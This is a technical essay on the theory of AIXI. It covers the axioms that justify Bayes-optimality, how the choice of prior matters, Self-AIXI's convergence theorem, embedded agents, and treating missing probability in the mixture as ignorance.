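Bayes-optimality does not depend on rewards. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, let the agent assign a utility to its whole history. They prove that an optimal policy exists if this utility is continuous, which means roughly that events in the distant future matter less and less. Without continuity, there may be no optimal policy. For example, if an action gives a reward of $1-1/t$ when the agent first takes it at step $t$, and the agent does not discount, it is always better to wait one more step.

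### An argument from axioms

An agent that maximises expected value under its own beliefs is Bayes-optimal for those beliefs, however odd they are. Bayes-optimality therefore has to be justified as a standard on other grounds, usually by a coherence argument that any agent whose preferences satisfy a few simple conditions must choose as if it maximised expected value under some set of probabilities. *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) gives such an argument for agents like AIXI, taking the rewards as given and deriving the probabilities.

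Their basic object is a contract $x=(x_1,\dots,x_m)$, which pays $x_i$ if event $i$ occurs. Negative payments are losses. A rational decision maker satisfies four axioms:

- It is willing to accept or to reject every contract, or is willing to do either.
- It is willing to accept $x$ exactly when it is willing to reject $-x$.
- If it accepts two contracts, it accepts any combination of them with non-negative multiples.
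- It accepts every contract that cannot lose, and accepts none that loses whatever happens.

It follows that there are unique probabilities $p_i$ such that the decision maker accepts a contract if $\sum_i p_ix_i$ is positive and rejects it if the sum is negative. The proof is geometric. The third axiom makes the acceptable contracts a convex cone, a region that contains all sums and positive multiples of its members. The first two imply that this cone and its mirror image together fill the space, and the fourth implies that the cone alone does not. The cone's closure is therefore a half-space, bounded by a plane through the origin. The direction perpendicular to that plane gives the probabilities.

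In the two-lever example, trying B instead of staying with A is a contract that pays 0.5 if B is good and −0.05 if B is bad. An agent that rejects it acts as if the probability of "B good" were at most 1/11. Suppose the agent accepts a contract that pays 1 if B is good and −0.2 if B is bad, which makes sense only if the probability is at least 1/6. The second axiom implies that it also accepts the reverse of the first contract, (−0.5, 0.05), and the third implies that it accepts three of these together with the other contract. It then loses 0.5 if B is good and 0.05 if B is bad, which the fourth axiom forbids.

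Sunehag and Hutter get from contracts to AIXI by treating the environments as the events and each policy as a contract that pays $V_\nu^\pi$ in environment $\nu$. A rational agent then chooses the policy with the highest $\sum_\nu w_\nu V_\nu^\pi$ for some weights $w_\nu$, which is AIXI's rule.

The four axioms are not enough when there are infinitely many environments. An agent could number the environments and judge each contract by the long-run average of its payments along the list, which would give every environment weight zero. To exclude such agents, Sunehag and Hutter require the decision about a contract to agree with the decision about its truncation, in which every payment after the first $j$ is zero, for all sufficiently large $j$.

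As printed, this condition also excludes AIXI. If the environments have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the truncations of the contract (1, −3, 3, −3, 3, …) have expected values of 1/2, −1/4, 1/8, −1/16 and so on, so the agent alternates between accepting and rejecting them forever. Such a contract exists whenever infinitely many environments have positive weight, as they do under a universal prior. Another condition in the same paper avoids the problem by requiring only that the expected values of the truncations converge to that of the full contract, which AIXI's do.

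### Why these axioms?

The first axiom is demanding because the agent must have an opinion on every possible contract. Sunehag and Hutter concede that an agent with a single task may not need probabilities. To choose between two equally good and cheap pizza services, for example, it only needs to believe that one is more often on time. AIXI also has a single task, maximising its reward.

An agent can also decline both the trial of B and the reverse contract. Suppose it considers every probability of "B good" from 0.05 to 0.2 reasonable and judges each contract by its worst case. The trial is then worth −0.0225 at worst and the reverse contract −0.06, so the agent wants neither. This violates the axioms, but the agent has not accepted a sure loss. The only objection is that it refuses both contracts. Sunehag and Hutter acknowledge that people often depart from expected-utility theory, and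 they regard the theory as better suited to designing agents than to describing people.

The axioms also concern preferences at a single moment. Sunehag and Hutter obtain Bayes' rule by defining an informed decision maker as one that keeps its earlier preferences about contracts that pay nothing if the observed event does not occur. The argument about switching policies gives a reason for this definition. If an agent chose the best complete plan at the start, updating in some other way would only make it worse off by its original preferences.

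### Why this prior?

An agent that accepts all the axioms can still choose its weights. The dogmatic prior, which makes AIXI imitate a policy chosen in advance, satisfies the axioms, and so does certainty that B is good. In a separate definition, Sunehag and Hutter require every environment to have a positive weight, but this still leaves the choice of reference machine open.

The agent's choices determine its weights only if the scale of value is also fixed. An agent that maximises expected value with weights $w_\nu$ makes the same initial choice as one that maximises the expected *share* of the optimal value in each environment, with weights proportional to $w_\nu V^*_\nu$. For the levers, the optimal values are 1 and 0.5, so weights of 0.2 and 0.8 become 1/3 and 2/3. The two criteria can lead to different choices once the agent updates both sets of weights on what it observes.

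*From AGI to ASI* describes the universal prior as mathematically motivated from first principles. Those principles favour short programs, but they do not determine which programming language to use. The paper mentions the usual reply, that any universal machine can simulate any other if a program of constant length is added, and grants that the choice of language may still matter in practice. For AIXI the choice also matters in theory, because the reply holds only for prediction.

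Leike and Hutter mention one natural-looking restriction, a "symmetric" prior under which an agent that acts at random has an intelligence score of 1/2. Fixing that score does not by itself exclude dogmatic priors. If the random agent scores 0.1 under a dogmatic prior, one can add an environment that always gives a reward of 1 and assign it 4/9 of the total weight. This raises the random agent's score to 1/2 but leaves AIXI's preferences the same, because the added environment rewards all actions equally.

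### Three responses to the negative results

Leike and Hutter themselves regard AIXI as a relative theory. Each reference machine has an AIXI that is best by that machine's measure, and no ranking of agents is independent of the machine. They attribute the difficulty to discounting, which forces the agent to start exploiting early, while it still relies heavily on its prior. They nevertheless allow that AIXI may serve as a gold standard.

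*From AGI to ASI*, whose authors include Hutter, Legg and Orseau, places AIXI at the end of a continuum of machine intelligence, as an upper bound that real systems can only approach. It refers readers to the 2024 textbook *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, by Hutter, David Quarel and Elliot Catt, for the full theory. The upper bound holds by definition as long as the agent and the intelligence score use the same universal Turing machine.

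The paper also makes the stronger claim that, although a specialised algorithm may beat AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks, AIXI is guaranteed to win eventually as the set becomes broader and approaches the Legg–Hutter score. This is true of any rival with a lower score, provided that the benchmarks' weights approach those of AIXI's prior, updated on whatever training data both have received. A broader set does not guarantee a win by itself, because if half of an ever-growing set of tasks are lever problems in which B is good, an agent whose prior makes that case improbable will keep losing on them. AIXI's margin can also be tiny, since a large enough lookup table scores almost as high.

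A third response is to replace AIXI with an agent that explores more, such as BayesExp or Inq. By AIXI's own standard, this need not cost much. Inq takes the Bayes-optimal action whenever it does not explore. Multiply the upper limits on its exploration probabilities by 0.001, so that it explores with a total probability of at most 0.001 at each step. Under geometric discounting with $\gamma=0.9$, its expected value then falls short of the maximum by at most

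$$\sum_{k\ge1}(1-\gamma)\gamma^{k-1}\cdot0.001\,k=\frac{0.001}{1-\gamma}=0.01$$

after every history, because the probability that it has explored within $k$ steps is at most $0.001\,k$. The proof that Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal works for any positive limits, so the modified agent is still strongly optimal in all computable environments, though it learns far more slowly. For a bounded horizon and a prior with finite entropy, an agent can therefore be almost Bayes-optimal at all times and also strongly asymptotically optimal.

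The choice between the two standards still matters in environments with traps, because an agent whose expected loss is at most 0.01 at any one time can be certain to be destroyed in the long run.

### Claims about AIXI that go too far

Some papers still claim more for AIXI than Bayes-optimality. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) calls an agent universal if, given enough time, it can match or surpass any other policy in all computable environments, and says that AIXI achieves this in theory. It also says that AIXI eventually behaves optimally in any environment to which it gives a positive prior probability. Orseau's theorem contradicts both statements. The two-lever example is enough to refute the second for Bayesian agents in general, since the agent gives "B good" a positive weight of 0.05 but never tries B, even when B is good.

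Part of the confusion may come from a result about Self-AIXI, the agent that Hayashi and Takahashi build on. Catt and colleagues introduced Self-AIXI in 2023 to avoid AIXI's exhaustive planning. It has a second Bayesian mixture, $\zeta$, over policies, with which it predicts its own future actions. At each step it takes the action with the highest expected value on the assumption that it will afterwards act as $\zeta$ predicts:

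$$\pi_S(h)=\arg\max_a V_\xi^{\zeta}(ha).$$

Each choice improves on the predicted behaviour by one step. The agent's record of past actions contains these improvements, so $\zeta$ can learn to expect more of them. As Hayashi and Takahashi restate the theorem,

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi_S}\big[V_\xi^*(h_{<t})-V_\xi^{\pi_S}(h_{<t})\big]\to0.$$

Both values are measured in the mixture $\xi$, so the theorem shows that Self-AIXI becomes as good as AIXI by AIXI's own estimate, not that either becomes optimal in $\mu$. For AIXI itself this difference is zero from the first step, even in environments where it forgoes half of the attainable reward forever. Hayashi and Takahashi nevertheless conclude that Self-AIXI will eventually match a fully informed agent in a wide class of "self-optimizing environments". Hutter's theorem supports this for a Bayesian agent whose mixture contains only such a class,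 but AIXI's mixture contains all computable environments.

The theorem also has demanding assumptions. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, $\zeta$'s predictions must converge to Self-AIXI's actual behaviour, and Catt and colleagues did not prove that their mixture ensures this. Self-AIXI's own policy must also be among those it considers. Later work met this requirement using reflective oracles, the idealised devices that also supply AIQI's grain of truth.

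That requirement alone is not sufficient, as the lever example shows. Let "B good" have a weight of 0.2, and let $\zeta$ contain two policies. One chooses levers at random. The other pulls A unless it has already pulled B, in which case it sticks with the better lever. Give the random policy a weight of 0.1. If the agent pulls B first, only the random policy remains possible under $\zeta$, so the agent expects to pull at random from then on and values this choice at 0.335. It values a first pull of A at about 0.493. Self-AIXI therefore pulls A, and does so at every later step, as the second policy prescribes. Its own policy is in the mixture and its predictions about itself come true, but its value in $\xi$ stays at 0.5, while AIXI's would be 0.56. For the theorem to hold, $\zeta$ must also predict well what the agent would do after actions that it never takes.

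### When the true environment is outside the class

AIXI is Bayes-optimal whichever environment is the true one. But every result that connects its expectations to the rewards it actually receives assumes that the true environment $\mu$ has positive weight. On-policy convergence and the self-optimizing theorems both need this assumption, because their proofs use $w_\mu$ as a lower bound or divide by it. Without it, AIXI could maximise an expected value that has little relation to the rewards it will actually receive.

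The assumption can fail even for a class that contains every computable environment. AIXI is not computable, so a world that contains a second AIXI is generally outside the class. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* states this without exceptions, but there are some. For example, if the second agent has a dogmatic prior and always pulls lever A, a program can reproduce its behaviour by printing "A" forever.

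The theorem that AIXI's forecasts become correct does not apply outside the class. Nor does a 1993 result by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer, that Bayesian players of a repeated game approach a Nash equilibrium if each gives some weight to the truth about the others. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. AIXI may still succeed outside the class, but neither result guarantees it.

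Adding the missing policy to the class does not solve the problem. If agent 2 adds agent 1's policy to its hypotheses, its mixture changes, and so does its best policy. Agent 1's class may not contain this new policy, and adding it changes agent 1's best policy too. Reflective oracles avoid this regress by providing a class that already contains the Bayes-optimal agents defined over it. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, consider this an excellent approach, partly because a program can approximate a suitable oracle in the limit. The resulting agent is Bayes-optimal for a larger class but still not asymptotically optimal, because the class includes all computable environments and so Orseau's argument applies.

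In their work on embeddedness, Wyeth and Hutter also examine Joint AIXI, a variant that drops the assumption that AIXI stands outside its environment and predicts actions and percepts together as a single sequence. They consider an environment in which each percept repeats the latest action. AIXI's mixture gives these percepts a probability of at least $w_\mu$, whatever the actions. Under Joint AIXI's mixture, some sequence of actions drives this probability to zero, because hypotheses that predict the actions well gain weight even if they predict the percepts badly.

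The sequence is not computable, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether Joint AIXI would ever choose it. They also show that the mixture learns every deterministic environment, whatever the actions, if one rescales its predictions to add up to 1. Joint AIXI is Bayes-optimal for its own mixture in either case, so Bayes-optimality does not show whether the agent learns.

For an agent that is part of its world, the meaning of "highest expected value" is unclear. Suppose the agent plays a game against a near-copy of itself. Each player gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other gets 0. An agent that is 90 per cent sure that its copy will choose as it does, and treats its own choice as evidence, expects 0.54 from cooperating and 0.28 from defecting. If it instead treats the copy's choice as fixed, defecting is better whatever the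 copy does. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* adopts the first rule, partly because it permits cooperation. The question does not arise for AIXI because its mixture assigns no probabilities to its own actions.

### Missing probability as ignorance

Decision makers who doubt that their hypotheses include the truth sometimes use a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, like the lever agent that considers every weight from 0.05 to 0.2. In their paper on ignorance, Wyeth and Hutter found that AIXI already does something similar. The probabilities in its mixture may add up to less than 1, and researchers usually interpret the missing part as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter propose treating it as ignorance about what happens next. AIXI's ordinary value is then the lowest expected value over all ways of distributing the missing probability, if rewards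 are never negative and 0 is a possible reward.

If 0 is not a possible reward, the two interpretations can lead to different choices. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, with the rewards halved, lever A always pays 0.5. Lever B pays 1, but half the probability goes missing at each pull. With $\gamma=0.5$, always pulling A is worth 0.5. If missing probability means death, always pulling B is worth only 1/3. If it means ignorance and the lowest possible reward is 0.5, always pulling B is worth at least 2/3. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability corresponds to a chance of death, and they admit that ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst.

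The proposal covers only part of AIXI's ignorance. Each distribution in the set fills in the mixture's missing probability and leaves its other predictions unchanged. If the true environment is outside AIXI's class, it may match none of these distributions, so an agent that assumes the worst within the set can still be wrong about the world.
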